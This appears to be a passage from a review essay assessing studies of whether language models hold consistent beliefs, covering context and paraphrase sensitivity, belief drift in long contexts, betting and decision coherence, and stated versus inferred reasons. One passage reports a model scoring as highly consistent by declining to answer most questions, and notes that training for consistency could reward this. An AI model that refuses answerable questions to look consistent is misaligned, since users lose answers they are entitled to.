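Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the model's answers to the question alone, and $P_1$ is the average distribution when one of a set of neutral sentences comes before the question. The distance $d$ ranges from 0 to 1, so a score of 1 means the added sentences made no difference.

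GPT-4.1 wrote the added sentences. Each had to be 5 to 15 words long, share the question's topic but not its names or numbers, and neither support nor contradict the answer. For example, "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" went in front of a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. To check neutrality, Wu and colleagues compared how many high-school statistics questions 26 models answered correctly with and without the sentences. The differences centred on zero. This rules out a general tendency to help or mislead, but sentences that helped on some questions could have offset others that misled. Wu and colleagues accept that the check doesn't prove every sentence neutral.

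For the distance, they mainly use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. When answers either match or don't, it needs only three numbers, each the share of answer pairs that match: *a* among the plain answers, *b* among the answers with added context, and *c* between the two sets. Then

$$C3 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - 2c)$$

In the Great Wall example, *a* is 0.81, *b* is 0.48 and *c* is 0.54, which gives a C3 of 0.90. The simple distance gave 0.65 for the same answers. Scores based on different distances are therefore not comparable, and a C3 of 0.90 does not mean that 90 percent of the answers survived.

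The terms *a* and *b* adjust for the baseline. If a model answers "yes" half the time with or without the added sentences, all three numbers are about 0.5 and the score is 1. A model that answers at random therefore counts as perfectly consistent across contexts, as long as its probability of answering "yes" stays the same. Averaging over the sentences can also hide real effects. If half the sentences make this model always answer "yes" and the other half make it always answer "no", the average is still 0.5 and the score is still 1.

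### How well C3 separates right answers from wrong ones

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families on six benchmarks. For each question, they collected 30 answers with added sentences and 30 without, all at temperature 1. They had found that the results settled after about 20. They then checked whether the models answered the high-scoring questions correctly.

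They report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model usually gets right has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen question it usually gets wrong. "Usually right" means right in at least half of its runs. An AUROC of 0.5 means the consistency score does no better than chance at telling the two kinds of question apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

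Three comparison scores, which take less compute, measure how often the answers agree when the same prompt is repeated, how often they agree across paraphrases, and how confident the model says it is.

| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrasing | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (short biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
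| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 predicts correctness best on every benchmark, while stated confidence barely predicts it at all. But C3 beats repeated sampling by only 0.015 to 0.079 AUROC, so asking the same question several times, without writing any neutral sentences, gives most of the same information. The content of the neutral sentences also matters little. On SimpleQA, random snippets of web text gave an AUROC of 0.801, and sentences from the small model Qwen3-8B gave 0.833, slightly better than sentences from GPT-4.1.

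The SimpleQA results are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Most models get most of these questions wrong, and C3 differed from the share of correct answers by only 0.166 on average, so the C3 scores must have been low. Yet a model that guesses a different name or date every time should score high, because *a*, *b* and *c* are then all near zero. Either the neutral sentences strongly affected the models' guesses, or the score as computed also counted random variation between guesses. The second seems more likely, since a simpler version of the score that uses only *c*, and so does count this variation, gave nearly the same results.

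On the statistics questions, C3 is barely better than chance on average, but its performance varies widely between models. Its AUROC was 0.793 for the largest Llama model and 0.753 for GPT-4.1, but 0.494 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The prompt also asked for a single letter, so models could not show their working on questions that often need it. Wu and colleagues point to another cause, a cluster of questions in the benchmark that models get wrong in the same way every time, presumably because of shared misconceptions about statistics.

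Ten more models answered only the statistics questions, because some are expensive reasoning models and others are obsolete. Across all 26 models, newer ones tended to have higher C3. The newest were GPT-5 and its smaller variants, from 2025, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

### What rewording does

Paraphrase studies cover more questions and more models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, using the original wording of each question and five paraphrases written by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model chose the same option for all six versions of 70 to 85 percent of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most of the rest drew two different answers, and only a few percent of questions drew three or four.

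Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did worse and one did better. The models' ranking barely changed, so the original questions are still reliable for comparing models. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models saw the older benchmarks during training and partly remember the wording, but the correlation between the drop in scores and a benchmark's age was weak and not statistically significant.

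Their evidence that the paraphrases kept the meaning is thin. They point out that the number of different answers grew as they added paraphrases, but adding a paraphrase can only raise that number or leave it unchanged. Paraphrases that changed the meaning would have produced the same growth. They plan manual checks for later work.

Faghih and colleagues used a stricter procedure, which makes their results more informative. They put questions from four benchmarks, two factual and two mathematical, to 13 models and let the models answer freely. Overall accuracy changed by no more than about 7 points between the original wording and the average paraphrase, and usually by much less, but individual answers changed a lot. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model got 16.9 percent right both in the original wording and by majority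 vote over all the wordings. Yet the two results differed on 23 percent of the questions, with as many correct answers gained as lost.

Stronger models were more consistent, but not fully so. GPT-4.1 gave a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to commit on 30 percent of the SimpleQA questions, depending on the wording. This figure doesn't capture changes from one wrong answer to another, because both count as "incorrect". On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4.1's results were mixed on only 8 percent. In experiments with six sizes of Qwen 3, larger models were more consistent, as were models that wrote out long reasoning before answering, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

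Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from faulty paraphrases. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and the two largest Qwen 3 models solved about 94 or 95 percent of the original problems. When the wording varied, each model got 15 to 17 percent of the problems right in some versions and wrong in others. It would be odd for models from two different developers to fail on harmless rewordings at almost the same rate. A simpler explanation is that a few paraphrases dropped a number or altered a condition. If 3 percent of paraphrases are faulty and each problem has five, about 14 percent of the problems have at least one faulty version. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking with several judges left their conclusions unchanged, and faulty paraphrases cannot explain why weak models did much worse than strong ones on the same wordings.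 Even so, the lowest rate that any good model achieves reflects noise in the test more than inconsistency in the model.

They also compare the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording with the share it gets right in every wording. They treat the first as an approximation of what the model knows and the second as what it can reliably use. For some models, trying other wordings produced correct answers to a further 30 percent of the questions. One possible explanation is that the models already knew these answers and the original wording failed to elicit them.

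However, asking a question in several wordings also gives a model several chances to guess correctly. A model with an independent one-in-five chance of being right on each of six wordings would get 74 percent of the questions right at least once, and almost none right every time, without any hidden knowledge. Faghih and colleagues tried to recover the supposed knowledge by having models paraphrase a question before answering it. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, but usually not by much. For GPT-3.5, paraphrasing mainly made the model decline to answer less often. Its correct answers on SimpleQA rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent.

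### Asking the same question every day

Most people use language models through products, and the company behind a product may change the model, its instructions or its access to web search at any time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then reviewed by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, which required a chatbot to give materially the same answer over time and across different ways of asking.

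Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer. Chatbots also repeatedly presented outdated figures as current, and rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four. The inconsistency Full Fact found is lower than the 15 to 30 percent in the paraphrase study, but the two studies measured different things. A fact-checker who reads for substance will pass two answers that differ in detail, and 22 questions is a very small sample. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which built a benchmark of questions about British public services, reports high levels of inconsistency in current systems.

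Asking a chatbot the same questions every day shows what answers users actually get, but not why an answer changed. A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may have sampled a different token, found a better web page or been updated. A change caused by an update would not be an inconsistency, because the update produces a different model. To separate these causes, a tester could ask each question several times each day and compare the variation within days with the variation between them.

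### Long conversations and long reading

The neutral sentences in the C3 experiments are at most 15 words long. In real use, a model may have a whole book or hours of conversation in its context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how such material affects a model's opinions. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, then asked the question again.

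The researchers recorded each model's stated beliefs, usually by asking it to choose between two opposing statements, and its behaviour, meaning which action or software tool it chose when the options implied different stances. For instance, a model might say whether it supports veganism and separately pick a restaurant. In one group of tasks, two models debated moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. In the other, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched the subject on the web, and then answered 51 questions about policies such as gun control. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed, followed by the percentage of behavioural choices that did.

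| Model | After debate | After reading | After web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |

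These percentages need a baseline, and Geng and colleagues report none in their main results. On a question with two options, a model that answered at random would change its answer half the time when asked again. GPT-5's 54.7 percent after a debate is close to that figure, so on its own it can't show whether the debate moved GPT-5 to the other side or just left it undecided. (When the other model used a set persuasion technique the figure reached 72.7 percent, which random answering would not explain.)

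The evidence is better for the reading task. GPT-5 changed only 1.7 percent of its stated political beliefs after web research, so random variation on those questions must be small, and most of the 13.5 percent change after reading is probably a real effect. Stated beliefs also shifted toward the politics of the text, whether conservative or progressive, and random variation would not produce this pattern. Conservative texts had the larger effect, probably because the models leaned progressive at the start and had more room to move in that direction.

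The amount of text also mattered, though its effect varied. In the persuasion conversations, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing up to the tenth. With conservative books, shifts grew as the model read more, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while with progressive books they came early or not at all. Behaviour and stated beliefs often shifted by different amounts. After web research, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 9.5 percent of its stated beliefs and 23.6 percent of its choices. The gap could reflect a mismatch between stated beliefs and behaviour, or the behavioural test could be noisier. Running each test twice with nothing in between would have shown which.

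AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), the researchers' plain-language summary, says Grok 4 was "trained on" the 80,000 words. In the experiment, the text was only in Grok's context, so a new conversation would start from its original opinions.

Whether these shifts are inconsistencies depends on what in the text caused them. A political book may contain good arguments, which would be a reason to change an answer. Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the arguments from that of the text's broad framing. They removed the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey question and had the model read the rest. On a selection of conservative texts and topics where Grok 4 had shifted in 90 percent of cases, it still shifted in 83 to 90 percent. They conclude that the broad framing causes most of the shift.

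But a text of 80,000 words has several thousand sentences, so even the largest cut left nearly all of the author's argument in place. When Grok read only the relevant sentences, it shifted in 77 to 90 percent of cases. Either part of the text was nearly enough by itself to shift the model, so the experiment doesn't show which part caused the shift when it read the whole text. A better control would be a book of the same length unrelated to politics, such as a beekeeping manual, because any shift after reading it would clearly be a context-dependent inconsistency.

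Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid the difficulty in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* by using puzzles instead of political questions. In their benchmark, BeliefTrack, a model has to discover a hidden rule or find the fault in a circuit as information comes in. The number of possible beliefs is finite, and a program can work out after every turn which of them the evidence still allows, which no program can do for a question like gun control. The researchers can therefore distinguish between a model that fails to update on evidence, one that drops a conclusion it should have kept, and one that reacts to irrelevant remarks.

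### Ability mistaken for consistency

A model may also give two different answers because the task is hard for it. For example, it might calculate 17 × 24 correctly when the question is worded one way and make an arithmetic error when it is worded another way. A consistency test counts this as a change of answer, though the model may have had no prior belief about the product. Better models make fewer such errors, so they will look more consistent even if their beliefs are no more stable.

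*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency with multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct, so a model cannot fail through lack of knowledge. It checks whether the model's belief stays the same after the context has grown, for example with more steps of reasoning. In this test, making a model larger did not by itself improve consistency, but further training on code and mathematics did.

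Faghih and colleagues found that larger Qwen 3 models were better at keeping their answers when the wording changed, but larger models also know more and calculate better. If the advantage of size disappears when every answer is correct, much of it may have come from ability. This is a hypothesis, because the two tests also differ in other ways. Researchers could test it by comparing large and small models only on questions that both get right equally often.

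Tsujimura and colleagues also found that the models with extra training on code and mathematics made more logical errors, even as their beliefs became more consistent. They take this to mean that consistent beliefs and answers that look consistent don't necessarily go together.

### Models that are steadily wrong

Consistency is a sign of accuracy only when the model is good enough. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, Lunardi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency, so less accurate models tended to stick to one answer more often. Among larger models, the correlation was 0.79. Results from the weakest models suggest a reason for the negative correlation. Falcon 7B, a small EuroLLM and two versions of BLOOM had the same accuracy as one another on each of the six benchmarks, between 22 and 27 percent, which is what a model would get by always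 choosing the same option number. The researchers kept the options in the same order across paraphrases, so such a model would look perfectly consistent, but shuffling the options would reveal the pattern.

A model can also be consistent by refusing to answer. In the experiments by Faghih and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B had mixed results on 4 percent of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 30 percent for GPT-4.1. But Llama was right on only about 1 percent of the questions, while GPT-4.1 was right on 38 percent. On a subset of the questions, Llama declined to answer 95 percent of the time. Anyone choosing between the two models by consistency score would pick Llama. Pres and colleagues warned that training for consistency alone could reward this kind of caution.

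Steady errors are more troublesome than refusals because they look like knowledge. Wu and colleagues therefore plot consistency against accuracy, averaged over their 16 models, and divide the questions into four groups. Models answer some questions correctly in every context, and others correctly only until the context changes, which may mean that they memorised the benchmark. They give scattered wrong answers to a third group and the same wrong answer each time to a fourth. Repeated questioning can expose the scattered errors without an answer key, but not the steady ones, because models repeat a shared misconception about standard deviation across contexts as consistently as they repeat a correct answer.

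## Testing whether many answers express one underlying belief

A model could give the same answer in every wording and context and still not act on it. If the answer expresses a belief, that belief should also affect the model's answers to related questions, including questions about what to do. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that puts the probability of an event at 60 percent but rejects a bet on it at odds of 2:1.

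At those odds, the model gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. With a credence of *p*, the expected gain is

$$2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$$

At a credence of 60 percent, the expected gain is 0.8 points, and the bet is worth taking at any credence above one third. In general, a bet that gains *r* points or loses one is worth taking at a credence above 1/(*r* + 1), so at 4:1 the threshold is 20 percent.

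The refusal has at least three possible explanations. The model may have no belief about the event and produce whatever text suits each question. It may have a belief but report it inaccurately, saying "60 percent" when the belief is closer to 30. Or the number may match its belief, but the model fails to follow the betting instruction, perhaps because training made it wary of gambling. Ordinary caution about money would rarely explain the refusal. A person with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of wealth equally, would refuse this bet only if the stake were about three quarters or more of everything they owned.

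Telling these explanations apart takes a pattern of decisions across many events, since a single refusal is consistent with all of them. If the model has no belief, its refusals should be unrelated to the probabilities it states. If it has a belief on a distorted scale, it should accept more bets as its stated probability rises, but start accepting at the wrong probability and make the same error in other kinds of decision. If the betting instruction is the only problem, the model should act on its stated probability in every decision except bets.

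### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared how confident seven models were with how they acted. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models. Depending on the experiment, they measured confidence by asking the model for a number, by reading the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" tokens, or by repeating the question and counting how often the answers agreed.

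The first experiment used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after the models' training data ended. Each model gave its confidence, then received the market's probability and an amount of money to bet, and was told to bet in line with its beliefs. A model with 60 percent confidence in "yes" should bet on "yes" if the market's probability is 40 percent. Each model chose the side its confidence implied at most 79 percent of the time, and strong models such as the GPT series chose the opposite side most of the time. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the bets their confidence implied than betting nothing would have been.

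The models mostly understood the task. When the market priced a fair coin at 25 or 75 percent for heads, only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side. Deference to the market price can't explain the results on real questions either, because it could make a bet smaller but not reverse it. A model with a credence of 60 percent might reasonably treat a market price of 40 percent as evidence and lower its credence. If its credence stays above 40 percent, "yes" is still the better bet, and if it falls to 40 percent, the model has no reason to bet.

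A model may also bet on the outcome it thinks more likely, whatever the price. If its credence is 30 percent and the market price implies 20 percent, it should bet "yes", but it would bet "no" because it thinks the event probably won't happen. The coin test could not reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. The models' choices followed some consistent rule, since the side they bet on correlated at about 90 percent between the two utility instructions. If that rule was to bet on the more likely outcome, the models had usable beliefs but bet badly.

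In the second experiment, models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool only if they were unsure. They were told the tool was reliable. Pal and colleagues checked whether each model searched less as its confidence rose, without setting a confidence level below which it should search. They used a rank correlation that equals 1 if searching always falls as confidence rises. The correlations were mostly positive but well short of 1, and were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities.

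The third experiment tested how models revise their beliefs. After a model answered, the researchers told it the answer was incorrect, without giving a reason. A model should change its answer more readily when its confidence is low. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than the open models. Asking the open models to include a confidence figure in their first answer strengthened the correlation between confidence and revision by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling. Having the figure in context may make it easier for a model to act on its uncertainty.

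More accurate models were somewhat more consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 between accuracy and consistency across the experiments. The correlation between calibration and consistency was only 0.17. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, about 70 percent of the claims to which it gives 70 percent probability are true. This definition doesn't involve the model's actions, so even a perfectly calibrated model can act in ways that don't fit its confidence.

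These correlations come from at most seven models. With seven, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the results can't rule out a fairly strong link between calibration and consistency. Good calibration doesn't guarantee consistency, however, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was well calibrated but sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap in decisions about whether to answer. Models kept answering even when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty, and they lost much more than they would have under a simple rule that used their own stated confidence to decide when to abstain. The stated confidence was informative, so the problem was how the models acted on it. Pal and colleagues, by contrast, suspect that their measures of confidence are imperfect and that models may have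 no fixed confidence to measure.

### Repeating a question until the answers settle

A different kind of test follows a single credence over time. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and will read a forecast tonight, which is equally likely to raise that figure to 80 or lower it to 40. The average of the two is 60, which matches their current credence. If they expected the average to be 70, they would have reason to raise their credence to 70 now. A rational person's expected future credence therefore equals their present credence. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

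Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied this test to multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question again and again in one output, with one letter per line. Since only a few letters were possible, they could calculate the exact probability of each option before every new answer. If *θₙ* stands for these probabilities after *n* answers *A*₁ to *Aₙ*, the martingale property requires that

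$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_{n+k} \mid A_1, \ldots, A_n] = \theta_n$$

for any number *k* of further answers. The probabilities may change in a single run, but they must not drift in a predictable direction when averaged over many runs. A model's own answers tell it nothing new about the world, so it has no reason to expect a change.

Llama 3.1 8B failed the test at first because its average probabilities on a commonsense question shifted over roughly the first five answers before levelling off. Kim and colleagues suggest that the accumulated answers give the model evidence of how divided its answers are, which steadies its next prediction. They compare the early drift to a warm-up period and conclude that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it can't access immediately.

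They propose two ways to shorten the warm-up. One is to ask the question in the ordinary way one or five times and paste these "seed" answers into the prompt. The other is to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions match its predictions from up to five answers later. Both reduced the drift in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and combining them worked best. The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama answered correctly on three benchmarks.

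| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Repeated answers | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Repeated answers after five seeds | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned model with five seeds | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

These figures make it doubtful that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief. Without seeds, the repeated answers were much less accurate than an ordinary answer. Seeds restored the accuracy, presumably because the model could imitate the ordinary answers they added to the context. The instruction to keep answering seems to have made the model's answers worse, so where they settle depends on the prompt.

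A model can also pass the martingale test without its answers expressing one underlying belief, because an average can hide differences between runs, as it can with C3. Suppose a model starts at 60 percent for option A, then ends at 100 percent for A in 60 percent of runs and at 100 percent for B in the rest. Its average probability for A is still 60 percent.

The fine-tuning can also stabilise a false belief, because it trains the model to match its own later predictions. Kim and colleagues found that less drift did not always mean better calibration. On CommonsenseQA, using five seeds raised Llama's average calibration error from 0.13 to 0.20, while combining the seeds with fine-tuning lowered it to 0.07. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

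### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for a way to test a model's beliefs without knowing its preferences. They gave four models information about patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate context, they asked each model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has inferred about the patient, an observer who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient's health from the model's decision.

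In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the decision contained further information about the disease, but usually not much. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, but only 5 to 6 percent for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The models' choices also mostly moved in the right direction as their stated probability rose. Only Llama clearly violated this condition, on one of the four tasks.

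Part of the extra information may come from noise in the stated probabilities. If a model writes 25 percent in one run and 35 in the next, neither figure is exactly its belief. A decision made in a separate run is then another reading of the same belief, and two readings predict better than one. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating the belief as a hidden number that every answer reflects imperfectly. (Wilder worked on both studies.)

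The researchers used 500 cases in each of three domains and collected 16 answers for each case. In the first domain, a model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden enemies, and judged whether a particular player was one of them. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

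| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability report | 3 | Give a number, choose a range, or choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20 percent |
| Stated costs | 4 | Missing a case costs four times as much as a needless screening |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

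The examples for the last three kinds of prompt are equivalent because in each, acting is right when the probability is above 20 percent. The other versions use thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 percent (the 2:1 bet).

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a decision prompt *j*, they modelled the probability *q* that the model acts as

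$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Each prompt has its own *α* and *β*, which stay the same across cases, and each case has its own *z*. Together, *α* and *β* set the point at which the model switches from declining to acting. A larger *β* makes the switch sharper. Suppose the model switches at one third, the correct point for the 2:1 bet, and *z* is 0.6. It accepts the bet 75 percent of the time if *β* is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time if *β* is 5. Smolin and Wilder required *β* to be positive, so a higher credence always makes action more likely. Without such limits, a single number could encode almost any pattern of behaviour.

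They estimated the prompt values on one set of cases and tested the predictions on another. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the reports. They scored the predictions mainly by concordance, the share of case pairs ranked in the right order, which is on the same scale as AUROC.

For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and predictability broadly rose with general ability, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, made almost no difference. For the strongest models, predictions also remained accurate for a type of decision prompt or a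 domain that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

A single stated probability measured the hidden number well. For the best models, its predictive power above chance was over 90 percent of that of all the other answers combined. Once Smolin and Wilder accounted for the inferred belief, the decisions contained little extra information about the true outcome. For highly capable models, violations were below 5 percent in relative terms. This is consistent with noise explaining part of the gap in the earlier medical study, although the two studies measured the gap differently.

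The same data help explain the refused bet. Weaker models often required a higher credence to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold or set of costs. Their answers still varied with the inferred belief, so the refusal does not necessarily mean that they have no belief. They seem to have a belief on a rough scale but apply the betting instruction poorly. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the framing had little effect, and the model switched close to the point that the instructions implied.

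The concordance figures are weaker evidence of one underlying belief than they appear, because the tasks make coherence fairly easy. Twelve of the 13 decision prompts state a threshold, costs or odds, and every prompt tells the model to reason before answering. A capable model can estimate the probability afresh each time and compare it with the stated threshold. Concordance therefore shows that the model's estimates are repeatable and that it can apply a rule to them, but not that the same belief would guide it in a task that never mentions chances. The plain decision comes closest to such a task, but each domain has only one.

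The cases could also produce some of the agreement. An old patient with diabetes and high blood pressure would get a high estimate from almost any competent judge, so one doctor's estimates would predict another's decisions fairly well. A useful control would be to predict one model's decisions from another model's probability reports. Only the extra accuracy gained by using the model's own reports would then be evidence of a belief particular to that model.

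In an additional experiment, Smolin and Wilder partly tested whether many answers express one belief. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked repeated questions after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the model had produced. Answers after one piece of reasoning helped predict answers after another, but answers that shared reasoning usually predicted each other better. Some of the belief therefore seems to come from the trained weights and some from the particular conversation. This matters for tests of lying such as the MASK honesty benchmark, which judge a model's statements against its beliefs.

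### Predictable choices and stated reasons

A model that acts on a steady belief might still explain its actions poorly. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options that differed in four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In the drug version, a model had to choose the drug with the better outcome for patients after five years, given each drug's efficacy, safety and durability, and how well patients would keep to the treatment. Other versions concerned public policy and software. Every problem involved a trade-off between attributes.

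Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. Each model answered four versions of each problem three times, with the order of the attributes and the labels of the options varied. They used the answers to 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute. They then predicted the choices in 100 new problems from these weights, and identified the attribute that counted most in favour of each predicted choice.

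The weights predicted 80.4 percent of the new choices, well above the rate for a simple rule such as counting the better attributes. But the attribute a model named as most important to its choice matched the one inferred from its behaviour only 61.0 percent of the time. Having the same model score how decisive each attribute was did no better overall. Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief", meaning that the models behave as if they had priorities but can only partly report them.

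The models did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced the drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models gave symmetry as their main reason in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of cases. Many of the mismatches between stated and inferred reasons occurred where two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. The reasons differed 42 percent of the time in those cases, compared with 11 percent where one attribute clearly dominated.

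The 61 percent figure also understates how well the models explained their choices. The inferred attribute is the one that best supports the predicted choice. The prediction was wrong in about 20 percent of cases, where a reason that supports the model's actual choice can't match the inferred attribute. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices was 61.0/80.4, or about 76 percent. On the same assumption, it was about 91 percent for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning and 58 percent for GPT-5-nano without it. These are upper limits, because some matches may have come from wrongly predicted choices, but the difference between the models is large.

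To check which attribute mattered, Freedman and Toni looked at 314 cases in which the stated and inferred attributes differed. Removing the inferred attribute from the problem changed the model's choice 59 percent of the time, while removing the stated one changed it 36 percent of the time. The inferred attribute was therefore usually the better guide to the model's choice, although the stated one often mattered too. Some of these changes must be noise, because in the main experiment two answers to versions of the same problem agreed only 73 percent of the time even when nothing had been removed.

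### How far the results conflict

The findings of Pal and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Smolin and Wilder partly because the two studies tested different models. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study also treated equivalent decisions differently and were especially reluctant to bet. The study's best results come from models newer than any that Pal and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was a strong model in 2025 and still often acted against its stated confidence.

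The two studies also define coherence differently. Suppose a model accepts 2:1 bets only when its credence is above 70 percent. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder estimate that switching point from the model's behaviour and can then predict its decisions well. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the one that the stated confidence implies, so they would count many of the same decisions as errors, and the model could fail their test. Smolin and Wilder's separate check of switching points is closer to this stricter standard, and only their strongest models did well on it.

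Freedman and Toni's results conflict even less with those of Smolin and Wilder. In both studies, a simple model of behaviour predicted new choices well. The studies differ in whether the language model reported a probability or a reason. A doctor may judge accurately that a patient is ill without knowing which symptom prompted that judgement. Likewise, a language model's stated probability may be more reliable than its explanation.

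A model's beliefs should also obey the laws of probability, but even strong models don't fully meet this standard. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of kidney disease at 30 percent and decides accordingly, but says the risk would be 10 percent if the patient didn't smoke and 20 percent if they did. The overall risk has to lie between those two figures, so the model's credences are incoherent, even though its decision follows from the 30 percent estimate. Yamin and colleagues found that most models made larger errors of this kind than a statistical model trained on the real data. The models that were good at matching decisions to beliefs did not necessarily do well on this test.

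*Latent Coherence* (2026) reports the same weakness in frontier models. The models' probabilities for a set of alternatives added up almost exactly to 1, but they often made mistakes when combining probabilities across the possible values of a variable they had to infer. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. The two most coherent models used about 400 to 500 tokens per answer, while several less coherent ones used at least nine times as many.

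*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities models gave in separate conversations often broke the rules of probability. Within a single dialogue, stronger models were mostly coherent. They may have had a more coherent belief there, or they may have adjusted each new number to fit the ones already in the context. A tester who wants to know whether separate answers express the same belief should therefore ask for them in separate conversations.

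A model can break these rules slightly and still have a high concordance. If it overstates every patient's risk by five points, its probabilities for illness and health may no longer add up to 1, but it still ranks the patients correctly. Smolin and Wilder's results support attributing an approximate degree of belief to the strongest models in decisions like the ones they tested, but don't imply that a model's credences are coherent as a whole.

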